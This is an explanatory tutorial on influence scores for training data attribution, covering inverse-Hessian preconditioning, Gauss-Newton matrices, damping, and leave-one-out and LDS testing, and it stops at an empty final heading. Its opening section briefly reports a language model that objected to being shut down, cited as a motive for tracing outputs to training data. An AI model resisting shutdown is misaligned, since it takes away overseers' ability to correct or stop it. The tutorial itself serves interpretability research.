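# Preconditioning influence estimates with the inverse Hessian and its natural-gradient approximations

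## What an influence score is and how it is tested

An influence score estimates how one output of a machine-learning model would change if the training data had lacked a particular example, or had contained it twice. Developers use these scores to investigate where a behaviour comes from. Anthropic's summary *Tracing model outputs to the training data* describes a language model that objected to being shut down. If the most influential texts had expressed nearly identical thoughts, that would have suggested that the model was splicing together passages from its training data, whereas texts related only by theme suggest that it has picked up a more general concept.

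Influence scores also help with debugging. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, after removing all but four of the children from the training data. Three of those four had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one such error, each of the four had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient.

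One could answer the question by retraining the model without the example, but a full training run for every example of interest is infeasible for a large language model. An influence score replaces the retraining with a calculation on the existing model. This calculation is difficult because it requires the inverse of a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. Much of the research on influence scores therefore concerns substitutes for that inverse, many of which optimisation researchers developed to speed up training.

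### Parameters, gradients and curvature

A neural network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, written as one long vector θ. A loss measures how badly the network does on an example, and training adjusts θ to make the average loss over all N training examples small. The gradient of a loss is the vector of its derivatives with respect to the parameters, and it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest.

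Suppose a model has only two parameters, a and b, and its average training loss is ½(100a² + b²). Plotted over the (a, b) plane, this loss is a long, narrow bowl, steep along a and shallow along b. Training ends at its lowest point, a = b = 0. From that point, a step of 0.1 along a raises the loss by 0.5, while the same step along b raises it by 0.005.

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. For this bowl it has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. These two numbers are its eigenvalues, because H multiplies a vector along a by 100 and leaves a vector along b unchanged. In a real network the axes of the bowl rarely line up with single parameters, but each eigenvector of H still gives an axis, and its eigenvalue gives the curvature along that axis, meaning how fast the loss bends. If an eigenvalue is negative, the loss bends downwards along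 that axis and the surface is not a bowl.

At the bottom of the bowl the gradient of the average loss is zero. The gradients of individual examples generally are not zero there; they cancel only in the average. An influence score uses one of them, the training gradient g, which is the gradient of the loss on the training example in question. It also uses a gradient from the output under study. The query is the input-output pair to be explained, the measurement is the number one reads from the model on it (its loss, say, or its log-probability), and the query gradient q is the derivative of that measurement with respect to the parameters. The score is

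qᵀH⁻¹g.

The product qᵀH⁻¹g can be read from right to left. The gradient g describes how the training example's loss changes with the parameters, H⁻¹ turns this into an estimate of how far the trained parameters would move, and q turns that movement into a change in the measurement. In the bowl, take g = q = (1, 1). The plain gradient dot product qᵀg is 2, and the two parameters contribute equally. Multiplying g by the inverse Hessian gives (0.01, 1), so the score becomes 1.01, nearly all of it from the flat direction b. Multiplying a gradient by an inverse curvature matrix is called preconditioning.

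### The sign of a score

Throughout, the score carries a plus sign, and dividing it by N gives the estimated change in the measurement when the example is removed. A helpful example has a positive score if the measurement is the query's loss, since the loss would rise without it, and a negative score if the measurement is a log-probability. Counting an example twice gives the same estimate with the opposite sign. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that a first-order approximation treats adding and removing symmetrically.

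Papers differ on the sign convention. The plus sign follows *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Koh and Liang, like Grosse and colleagues, use a minus sign because they define influence as the effect of giving an example more weight. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) also describes the effect of more weight but prints the formula with a plus sign. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), positive scores mark harmful examples, meaning those whose removal lowers the held-out loss. Anyone comparing two published rankings therefore has to check which end of each list holds the helpful examples.

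### From regression diagnostics to neural networks

The idea is older than deep learning. In 1974 the statistician Frank Hampel described the influence curve, which shows how an estimate responds to a tiny amount of extra data at a given point. From 1977 on, Dennis Cook studied how far a fitted linear regression model moves when an analyst deletes one observation. Koh and Liang, who recount this history, also cite a related method from 1972, Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife. The datasets were tiny by present standards. One that Cook and Weisberg used in 1980 had 24 observations and 10 parameters, which is small enough to invert the matrix exactly.

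Koh and Liang brought the method to neural networks in 2017, and in 2023 Grosse and colleagues applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The classical theory assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it, but neural networks usually satisfy neither condition. Researchers now often interpret the score as an approximation to a different target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which stays closer to the trained model. They then have to test by experiment whether the scores also predict the effect of retraining.

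### Leave-one-out retraining

The most literal way to test an influence score is to delete one example, retrain the model and record the change in the measurement. Koh and Liang did this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They first used logistic regression, a simple classifier that meets the assumptions of the theory, and chose a test image it misclassified. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely for the 500 training images with the largest scores. They then tried a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had not converged and whose Hessian had negative eigenvalues. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86 over the 100 most influential images.

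The second figure covers only the 100 images with the largest predicted effects, where a signal is easiest to see. The retraining also started from the trained network's parameters and ran for 30,000 more steps, so a new random initialization could not affect the comparison. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) objects that results obtained this way may partly reflect the additional training, especially in a network that has not converged.

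A larger problem with training from scratch is that two networks trained on identical data give different outputs if their random seeds differ, because the seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. Removing one of N examples shifts the output by an amount on the order of 1/N. Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, that N is 10,000, a typical removal changes the query's loss by 0.0001, and a new seed changes it by 0.01. Averaging over R runs divides the seed noise by √R, so it takes 10,000 runs for each removed example just to bring the noise down to the size of the effect.

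*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports leave-one-out tests on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The distributions of outputs after different removals were broad and almost coincided, and the correlation between predicted and measured outputs was close to zero. The correlation rose when the comparison used averages over a very large number of seeds. The scores were therefore informative, but the original test was too noisy to show it, so a low leave-one-out correlation from a few runs is weak evidence against a method.

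Careful design can reduce the noise in a leave-one-out test. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on attribution for large datasets, describes such a test on the language model GPT-2 small. Within each seed, the full run and the 50 runs with one example missing shared initial weights and batch order, so much of the randomness was the same in the runs being compared. The experimenters drew the 50 examples at random before computing any scores, which avoids the selection in Koh and Liang's test. With 50 seeds, the test still took 2,550 training runs to cover only 50 examples.

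The scores themselves are also noisy, because they depend on the particular network used to compute them. *f-INE* (2025) cites several earlier findings that current methods are extremely sensitive to the seed, initial weights, batch size and data order. Wang and colleagues average scores over several trained networks to reduce this noise.

### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many examples at once produces a larger effect. In the invented case above, suppose the effects of the 10,000 examples add up and vary by about 0.0001 from one example to another. The loss then varies by about 0.005 between random halves of the data used for training, which is fifty times the effect of a single removal. Reducing the seed noise to the size of the effect takes four runs per subset, compared with 10,000 for a single removal.

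The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced, builds on this. The experimenter draws random subsets of the training data, all the same size and often half of the full set, trains a model on each, and records the measurement on the query. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its examples' scores. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded measurements. It is 1 if they rank the subsets in the same order, 0 if the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Experimenters usually average it over many queries.

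Suppose four training examples have scores A = 3, B = 1, C = 0 and D = −2, and the measurement is the query's loss. Positive scores mark helpful examples, so a higher sum of scores predicts a lower loss. Rank 1 in the table is the lowest loss.

| Examples kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| A, C | 3 | 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
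| B, D | −1 | 3 | 1.4 | 3 |
| C, D | −2 | 4 | 1.6 | 4 |

The first two subsets have swapped ranks, and the other two have the same rank in both orderings. For m subsets without ties, Spearman's formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. Here Σd² is 2 and m is 4, so the LDS is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If high sums were ranked as high losses instead of low ones, the same data would give −0.8, so a mistake about sign conventions shows up in practice as an LDS with the wrong sign.

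Multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change the LDS, and neither does adding a constant to every score, because all the subsets have the same size. The LDS therefore does not measure whether a method gets the size of an effect right. A single bad estimate can lower it sharply. If the method had given D a score of 6, the sums would be 4, 3, 7 and 6, and the LDS would fall to −0.8 even though the other three scores are unchanged. Wang and colleagues warn of this sensitivity to outliers.

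Adding up scores is a strong assumption, and the best support for it comes from *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022). They trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and many more on subsets of other sizes. For each test image, they then fitted a linear function that predicts a model's output from which training images were in its subset. On new random subsets, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the expected outputs. An additive rule can therefore predict the results of retraining very well, at least for random subsets. However, Ilyas and colleagues fitted their weights to hundreds of thousands of retrained models, while an influence score has to approximate those weights using only one or a few models.

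Additivity also limits what the test can show. If two training examples are near-duplicates, removing either may change almost nothing while removing both changes a great deal, and no two individual scores can be added to match both results. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes more generally that different patterns of joint effects can have the same individual scores, and would then receive the same LDS.

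The LDS is nonetheless the usual test. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) lists it with leave-one-out correlation as a widely accepted test, and *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library for computing attribution scores, includes it. It takes relatively little computation but still requires training many models. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough when averaging over many queries. Hong and colleagues used 100 subsets with 50 seeds each, or about 5,000 training runs per setting, on a dataset of 1,617 tiny images. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 a thousand times. For models too large to retrain, *Bergson* offers a proxy that checks whether the scores retrieve facts that logically entail the query.

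Even with these numbers, some noise remains in the result. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) observes that all queries share the same training runs, so their errors are correlated and cannot be averaged away by adding queries, as independent errors could. Noise in the outcomes also tends to pull the correlation towards zero, so even perfect scores would have a correlation below 1. This makes LDS values hard to compare between papers that use different numbers of seeds. It is safest to score every method against the same retrained models.

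## Why the gradient dot product is multiplied by the inverse Hessian

Removing a training example removes its gradient from the total, so the parameters move to a new minimum. They move much less in directions where the loss on the remaining examples curves sharply than in directions where it is nearly flat. A plain dot product of the two gradients ignores this difference, and multiplying by the inverse Hessian accounts for it. Koh and Liang derive the formula with a short calculation in an appendix, which Hong and colleagues condense to a few lines.

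### Deriving the score

Let J(θ) be the average loss over the N training examples and L(θ) the loss on one of them. Adding weight ε to that example changes the training objective to J(θ) + εL(θ), and we call the new optimum θ(ε). Setting ε = 0 gives the trained model, ε = 1/N adds a second copy of the example, and ε = −1/N removes it.

At an optimum the gradient vanishes:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(θ(ε)) = 0.

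This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to ε must also be zero. The chain rule and the product rule give

∇²J(θ(ε)) · dθ/dε + ∇L(θ(ε)) + ε∇²L(θ(ε)) · dθ/dε = 0.

At ε = 0 the last term drops out, ∇²J is the Hessian H and ∇L is the training gradient g. What remains is H · dθ/dε + g = 0, and solving it gives the rate at which the parameters move:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g.

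The measurement on the query depends on ε only through the parameters, so by the chain rule its derivative with respect to ε is qᵀ · dθ/dε = −qᵀH⁻¹g. Removing the training example corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the estimated change in the measurement is +qᵀH⁻¹g/N.

The derivation relies on four assumptions. The losses must have second derivatives, so that H exists. There must be a unique optimum for every ε near zero, so that θ(ε) is a single set of parameters; Koh and Liang ensure this by assuming that the average loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped everywhere. Training must have reached the optimum for ε = 0, because the calculation starts from a gradient of zero and evaluates g, q and H at that point. Finally, H must be invertible. If it has a zero eigenvalue, the loss is flat to second order along some direction, and the equation H · dθ/dε = −g has either no solution or infinitely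 many.

Koh and Liang describe their derivation as not fully rigorous. Grosse and colleagues justify it with the implicit function theorem, which guarantees a smooth path θ(ε) for small ε if the gradient is zero at the starting point and H is invertible there. Neural networks usually violate these conditions, which is why researchers replace H with other matrices. Stopping slightly short of the optimum may do limited harm, however. Koh and Liang show that near a local minimum the formula still approximates the effect of reweighting the example and taking one Newton step (a jump to the minimum of a local quadratic approximation to the loss), up to a constant that is the same for every training example and so does not affect their ranking.

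Setting ε = −1/N leaves the other N − 1 losses divided by N rather than N − 1. This does not move the optimum unless the training loss includes a penalty on large weights. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) points out that, with such a penalty, the mismatch is equivalent to changing the penalty's strength by an amount of order 1/N.

### How curvature can reverse a ranking

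Consider again the loss ½(100a² + b²), whose Hessian has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. Let the query gradient be q = (1, 1), and let training examples A and B have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1). The dot products with q are 3 for A and 1 for B, so A looks three times as influential.

We can check the preconditioned scores by computing the new optimum directly. Extra weight ε on A adds 3εa to the loss, and 50a² + 3εa is smallest at a = −0.03ε. Extra weight ε on B adds εb, and ½b² + εb is smallest at b = −ε. The measurement therefore falls by 0.03ε for A and by ε for B, which matches the preconditioned scores of 0.03 and 1. Although A has the larger gradient, the loss has 100 times the curvature along a as along b, so B is about 33 times as influential as A.

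The steepness comes from the rest of the training data. If many examples depend on the value of a, moving a raises the loss on all of them, which keeps a near its current value. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points. An example has more influence if its gradient points in a direction that has little effect on the loss of the others.

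Leaving out the inverse Hessian can also give a score the wrong sign. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. If x is an image's vector of pixel values and y = 1 or −1 is its label, the gradient of the loss on that image is −y·x times a positive number. The dot product of a training gradient and a query gradient is therefore a positive number times the product of the two labels times x·x_query. Pixel values are never negative, so x·x_query is never negative either, and the dot product can never score a training image as harmful to a query with the same label. The inverse Hessian replaces x·x_query with xᵀH⁻¹x_query, which can be negative, and many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful to a query that showed a 7.

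### The choice of units

A second defect of the dot product is that it depends on the units of the parameters. Suppose a programmer stores a′ = 10a instead of a and divides by 10 wherever the model needs a, so the model's predictions don't change. In the new units the loss is ½(a′² + b²), with curvature 1 in both directions, and every derivative with respect to the first parameter is a tenth of what it was. The gradients are now q = (0.1, 1), A = (0.3, 0) and B = (0, 1).

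| First parameter stored as | Dot product, A | Dot product, B | Preconditioned score, A | Preconditioned score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 10a | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 | 1 |
| a/10 | 300 | 1 | 0.03 | 1 |

The dot product for A varies by a factor of 10,000 over the three rows, although the model and the data are the same. The preconditioned scores stay the same, as they do under any invertible linear change of parameters θ′ = Sθ. Gradients become S⁻ᵀg and S⁻ᵀq, the Hessian becomes S⁻ᵀHS⁻¹, and S cancels in the product q′ᵀH′⁻¹g′. A score that estimates the effect of retraining should not depend on the units, because the optimum that retraining reaches does not depend on them.

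In the middle row the two scores agree because the Hessian is the identity matrix. In general, the preconditioned score equals the dot product we would get if we measured the parameters in units that gave the loss the same curvature in every direction. Using the plain dot product amounts to assuming that the parameters already have such units, and we have little reason to assume this for neural networks. Many of them use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 changes the gradients and their dot products without changing any of the network's outputs.

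### Checking the formula on a fitted line

Linear regression allows an exact check because we can refit by hand. For example, we can fit a line y = wx to the points (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0), with loss ½(wx − y)² on each. The best slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is 2/6, or 0.33. Without the point (2, 0) it is 2/2 = 1, so removing that point raises the slope by 0.67.

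For the influence estimate, the measurement is the slope itself, so q = 1. The Hessian is the average of x², which is 2, and the gradient on the last point is x(wx − y) = 2 × 0.67 = 1.33. The estimated change is 1.33/(2 × 3) = 0.22, which has the right direction but is a third of the true size.

The assumptions all hold here, so the error comes from extending a rate of change too far. Give the last point weight t, with t = 1 for the original fit and t = 0 for removal. The best slope is then 2/(2 + 4t), which changes at a rate of −0.22 per unit of t when t = 1. The formula uses that rate all the way to t = 0, but the slope changes faster as the weight falls, because lowering the point's weight also reduces the curvature of the loss. The estimate for removal is therefore too small. The estimate for adding a second copy of the point is too large, since the slope falls by 0.13 and the formula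 gives 0.22.

The gap between the estimate and the true effect of removing a point depends on the point's leverage, which in this example is its x² as a share of the total, 4/6 or 2/3. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) defines leverage generally as a diagonal element of X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, where the rows of X are the inputs, and explains that it measures how much of an outlier the input is among the others. For least squares, the exact effect of removing a point is the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage. With h = 2/3 the divisor is 1/3, which accounts for the factor of three. For either of the other points, h is 1/6, and the estimate of −0.11 is close to the true change of −0.13.

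Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, show that this error can change which example ranks first. In one of their regressions, one point had the largest influence estimate, but removing a different point, the one with the highest leverage, changed the prediction most. They also connect the correction factor 1/(1 − h) to higher-order terms, since it equals 1 + h + h² + … and the influence estimate keeps only the 1. They conclude that influence estimates can correlate well with the true effects overall and still be inaccurate for extreme examples, which are often the ones an investigator wants to find.

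In least squares the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With 10 parameters and 10,000 examples the average is 0.001 and the correction hardly matters, but it matters a great deal when there are almost as many parameters as examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trace the problem to the influence formula's Hessian, which is computed on the full dataset and so includes the curvature that the removed example contributes. They instead use the Hessian of the remaining data for each example. For logistic regression and related models this again means dividing by 1 − h, with a suitably generalised leverage, and it needs no further matrix inversion.

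Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction with logistic regression on five datasets of images, text and audio, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitting. The ordinary estimates were usually too small, while the corrected ones were close to the actual changes. On a dataset of film reviews with 512 features, the ordinary and corrected estimates agreed when examples far outnumbered features and diverged as the training set shrank. A strong penalty on large weights also brought them together, because the penalty adds curvature that remains when an example is removed. These results are not a reason to leave out the Hessian, since the uncorrected formula divides by slightly too much curvature, whereas the dot product ignores curvature entirely.

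### What the dot product measures

One gradient step on the training example, with learning rate η, moves the parameters by −ηg. If the step is small, the query's loss changes by about −ηqᵀg. A positive dot product therefore means that the step lowers the query's loss, by an amount roughly proportional to the dot product.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) builds a method called TracIn on this fact. In its ideal form, TracIn follows a training run that uses one example per step and credits each example with the drop in the query's loss on the steps that used it. These credits add up exactly to the total drop in the query's loss over the run. Recording every step is impractical, so the working version sums ηqᵀg over a few saved checkpoints (copies of the parameters from different points in training), assuming that each example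 appears once between consecutive checkpoints.

The first-order estimate approximates the effect of a single step well. On a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in loss at each step for 100 test images. The choice of checkpoints matters more. One checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step sum better than the final one did, because gradients shrink once the loss has levelled off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

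The method has practical advantages. It needs only gradients and checkpoints, which any training code can produce, and no matrix inversion. It does not assume that training has converged, and Garima and colleagues say modern networks rarely converge. In their experiments, it found more mislabelled images than influence functions did, although finding label errors is a different task from predicting the effect of removing a training example.

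Garima and colleagues also object to defining influence by removal, because deleting one of several near-duplicates can hide how much they matter together. The line through the origin shows a mild version of this problem. Removing one of the two points at (1, 1) lowers the slope by 0.13, but removing both lowers it by 0.33, more than twice as much. Influence scores give each copy −0.11, so they do register the copies, but the sum of −0.22 still underestimates the effect of removing both. The objection is a sound reason to consider groups of examples, but it does not show that a sum of gradient steps predicts the effect of removing a group.

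Many researchers skip the checkpoints and compare gradients only at the final parameters. Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, describe this as an influence function with the Hessian set to the identity matrix. A common variant divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, giving their cosine similarity. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) explains that some outlying examples have very large gradients, and the dot product overestimates their influence. Preconditioning does not remove this problem entirely. When Liu and Yang retrained a logistic regression model, leaving out each of 100 training images in turn, the errors of both Hessian-based and trajectory-based estimates grew in proportion to the length of the gradient. Cosine similarity also loses information, because an example with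 a longer gradient does change the parameters more, and dividing by the length removes that difference.

### What happens after the step

TracIn credits an example with the immediate effect of each step, as if later steps did not change that effect. Liu and Yang write out the derivative of the final parameters with respect to an example's weight and find two parts: the steps taken on the example itself, and a term containing the Hessian, which TracIn omits, that carries their effect through the rest of training.

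Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent multiplies a displacement by 1 − ησ, where η is the learning rate and σ is the curvature in that direction. Take the loss ½(100a² + b²) with a learning rate of 0.005. A displacement along a halves at every step, so about a thousandth of it is left after ten steps. A displacement along b shrinks by 0.5% per step, so about 95% of it is left. If example A moved the parameters along a and example B moved them along b, training on the other examples quickly undoes A's effect but leaves most of B's. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* describes training as "forgetting" displacements in high-curvature directions.

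Now suppose we start from the optimum, give one example extra weight, and continue training on all the data for K steps. The example's gradient moves the parameters at every step, and the effect of each earlier move decays. The table shows the resulting drop in the query's loss per unit of extra weight, to first order in that weight, beside the running total of ηqᵀg.

| Steps (K) | Sum of dot products, A | Sum of dot products, B | Actual effect, A | Actual effect, B |
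|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.394 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 5 | 0.030 | 0.993 |

After one step, the dot products match the actual effects exactly, and A has three times the effect of B. By the tenth step, B has the larger effect. The sums of dot products keep growing as long as training continues, while the actual effects level off at the preconditioned scores, 0.03 for A and 1 for B.

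The effects of a constant push along a direction of curvature σ add up as a geometric series. After K steps at learning rate η, the push has moved the parameters by (1 − (1 − ησ)ᴷ)/σ times its strength. This approaches 1/σ as K grows, and combining all directions gives H⁻¹. The inverse Hessian is therefore the sum of all the pushes after later steps on the rest of the data have partly undone them. Liu and Yang prove that, for gradient descent on the full dataset with a constant, sufficiently small learning rate, the shift in the final parameters per unit of weight taken off an example tends to H⁻¹g if training converges and the Hessian is invertible.

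By the same rule, the dot product is the better choice along a direction where ησK is much smaller than 1. Curvature has had little effect on the displacement there, so the displacement is about ηK, as a sum of dot products assumes. After 100 steps, direction b has only partly converged. The actual effect of B is 0.394, which is closer to the dot-product total of 0.5 than to the preconditioned score of 1. For A, the preconditioned score is accurate and the dot-product total is 50 times too large. A network that stops training early will have directions of both kinds, so neither the identity matrix nor the exact inverse Hessian suits all of them.

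## Replacing the Hessian with a matrix that can be inverted

Neural networks usually violate the assumptions behind qᵀH⁻¹g, so researchers compute qᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g instead. The Gauss-Newton matrix G is a part of the Hessian with no negative eigenvalues, so adding λI, with a positive damping value λ, gives an invertible matrix. The resulting score is well defined, but it is less clear that it still estimates the effect of removing a training example.

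### Why the Hessian has no usable inverse

We can see what goes wrong in a network with two weights. It has one input x and one ReLU unit, and its output is u = w₂·ReLU(w₁x). We train it on one example, with x = 1 and a target of 1, using the loss ½(u − 1)². When w₁ is positive, the output is w₁w₂.

Every pair of positive weights whose product is 1 fits this example perfectly, so there is no unique optimum θ(ε) to differentiate. The pair that training reaches depends on the starting point. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) points out that networks with more parameters than training examples generally have this problem. Retraining from the original starting point can then produce different parameters than retraining from the trained parameters.

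At the optimum (1, 1), all four entries of the Hessian are 1. Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so it has no inverse. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction (1, −1), which raises one weight and lowers the other, leaving their product unchanged to first order.

Now suppose that training stops early, at (0.5, 0.5), where the output is only 0.25. The Hessian has 0.25 on its diagonal and −0.5 off it, so its eigenvalues are 0.75 and −0.25. Its inverse exists but is misleading. The gradient, (−0.375, −0.375), lies in the direction with the negative eigenvalue, so the formula dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g gives (−1.5, −1.5). According to the formula, extra weight on the example would lower both weights and push the output further from its target, whereas a gradient descent step would raise them.

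*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) deals with non-invertible Hessians by dropping the Hessian and estimating influence from parameters sampled around the trained ones. More commonly, researchers keep the influence formula and replace the Hessian with a matrix that can be inverted.

### Splitting the Hessian in two

The loss on an example depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs u. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is Jᵀ times the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Differentiating once more with the product rule gives

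∇²L = JᵀH_outJ + Σₖ (∂L/∂uₖ) ∇²uₖ,

where H_out holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The first term comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs, and the second from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. Averaging both over the training data splits the Hessian into H = G + R, with G = E[JᵀH_outJ].

For the small network at (0.5, 0.5), G has 0.25 in every entry, while R has zeros on its diagonal and −0.75 off it. The eigenvalues of G are 0.5 and 0, so the negative eigenvalue of the Hessian came from R. In general, vᵀGv is the average of (Jv)ᵀH_out(Jv) for any direction v, which cannot be negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. For softmax outputs with cross-entropy, G also equals the Fisher matrix.

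Hong and colleagues describe two situations in which R is small. In the first, the network fits every training example well, so each ∂L/∂uₖ is close to zero. This is a stronger condition than convergence, which only requires the examples' gradients to average to zero. A regression model trained on noisy targets can be exactly at the minimum of its loss and still have large errors on individual examples. In the second, the network is very wide, and its outputs stay almost linear in the parameters throughout training if the initialization is suitable and the learning rate is small, so each ∇²uₖ is close to zero.

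In the small network, the output is linear in each of w₁ and w₂ when the other is fixed, so only its mixed second derivative is non-zero. The same holds for whole layers of larger ReLU networks, so R is zero within each layer but not between layers. Using G in place of H therefore adds no further error to a method that treats each layer separately, because the parts it keeps are the same in both matrices. It does add error if the method keeps the terms between layers. In the small network at (0.5, 0.5), for example, the off-diagonal entry is −0.5 in H and 0.25 in G.

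Hong and colleagues caution that R can contain real curvature, both positive and negative. Optimisation researchers prefer G largely because it is numerically stable, which does not show that R is irrelevant to influence scores. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, dropping R did the most harm early in training and little near convergence.

### What damping does

G usually has zero eigenvalues too, so it needs damping. Damping adds λ to every eigenvalue σ, so the inverse scales the component along each eigenvector by 1/(σ + λ) instead of 1/σ.

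| Eigenvalue | No damping | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.0010 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 909 | 9.9 | 0.0010 |

With λ = 0.1, the multipliers for the two larger eigenvalues stay nearly the same, while the multiplier for the third falls from 1,000 to 9.9. No multiplier can exceed 1/λ, which is 10 here. For the small network at (0.5, 0.5), the same λ gives dθ/dε = (0.625, 0.625), so extra weight on the example now moves the output towards its target.

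One can also damp H itself. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) does this, choosing λ and a step size so that an iterative inversion converges despite negative curvature. The weakness is that λ has to exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue. In the small network, λ = 0.26 turns the eigenvalue of −0.25 into 0.01, so the inverse multiplies the direction of negative curvature by 100 and the other direction by about 1.

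Besides making the matrix invertible, damping resembles stopping training early. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.005, examples A and B in the two-parameter bowl had effects of 0.030 and 0.394, against undamped scores of 0.03 and 1. When the curvature is not negative, training for K steps at learning rate η cannot move the parameters by more than ηK times the gradient. Damping similarly limits the movement to 1/λ times the gradient, so a natural choice is λ = 1/(ηK), which is 2 here. The damped scores are then 0.029 and 0.33, which brings B's score much closer to its actual effect. Bae and colleagues likewise note that, for quadratic losses, early stopping acts much like a penalty on distance from the starting point.

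However, damping makes the scores depend on the units of the parameters again. If a programmer stored 1,000a instead of a, the undamped score of example A would remain 0.03. With λ = 0.1, it would drop to 0.00003, because the curvature in the new units is far below λ.

### Choosing λ

The simplest choice of λ is a fixed number. Bae and colleagues used 0.001 in most of their experiments and 0.01 for a small language model. A fixed value does not adjust to the scale of the curvature, which varies between models and between layers. Grosse and colleagues instead set each layer's λ to 0.1 times the mean eigenvalue of that layer's curvature matrix. With this rule, multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies λ by the same constant, so the ranking of the examples stays the same.

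The mean eigenvalue can be a poor basis for choosing λ when a few eigenvalues are very large. For eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.001, the mean is about 34, so the rule gives λ ≈ 3.4 and multipliers of roughly 0.01, 0.23 and 0.30. The two smaller eigenvalues have similar multipliers even though they differ by a factor of a thousand.

With too much damping, the scores approach the gradient dot product. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) state in *Steering by Influence* that λ times the damped score tends to the dot product as λ grows. One can check for this by comparing the two rankings. If they are nearly identical, the curvature matrix is contributing little. Wang and colleagues split the preconditioned gradient into parts with different levels of curvature and found that the low-curvature parts, which heavy damping suppresses, were essential for good scores. Stopping an iterative solver early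 also suppresses these parts, so the effective damping is larger than the chosen λ.

With too little damping, noise in the curvature estimate dominates the result. Suppose the true eigenvalue in some direction is 0.001 and an estimate from a sample of the data gives 0.002. Without damping, the multiplier falls from 1,000 to 500, but with λ = 0.1 it falls only from 9.9 to 9.8. Typical symptoms of too little damping are extremely long preconditioned gradients, solvers that fail to converge, and rankings that change with the sample used to estimate the curvature.

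A pseudo-inverse is an alternative to damping that inverts the larger eigenvalues and sets the multipliers of the others to zero. Hong and colleagues used one with a cut-off of 10⁻⁴, because damping would have blurred the differences between the curvature matrices they were comparing. Damping gives nearly flat directions the largest multipliers, whereas the pseudo-inverse ignores them. Hong and colleagues did not test sensitivity to the cut-off or to λ, but they recommend trying values of λ from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹ and reporting the LDS for each.

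The choice of multiplier makes no difference for a direction that is flat because of an exact redundancy. For example, rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit changes no output, so the gradients of every example and of any measurement on the outputs have zero component along that direction. The direction then contributes nothing to the influence estimate, whatever the multiplier. The choice matters for directions that are nearly flat, or flat on the training data but not for the query.

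### Whether the score still answers the original question

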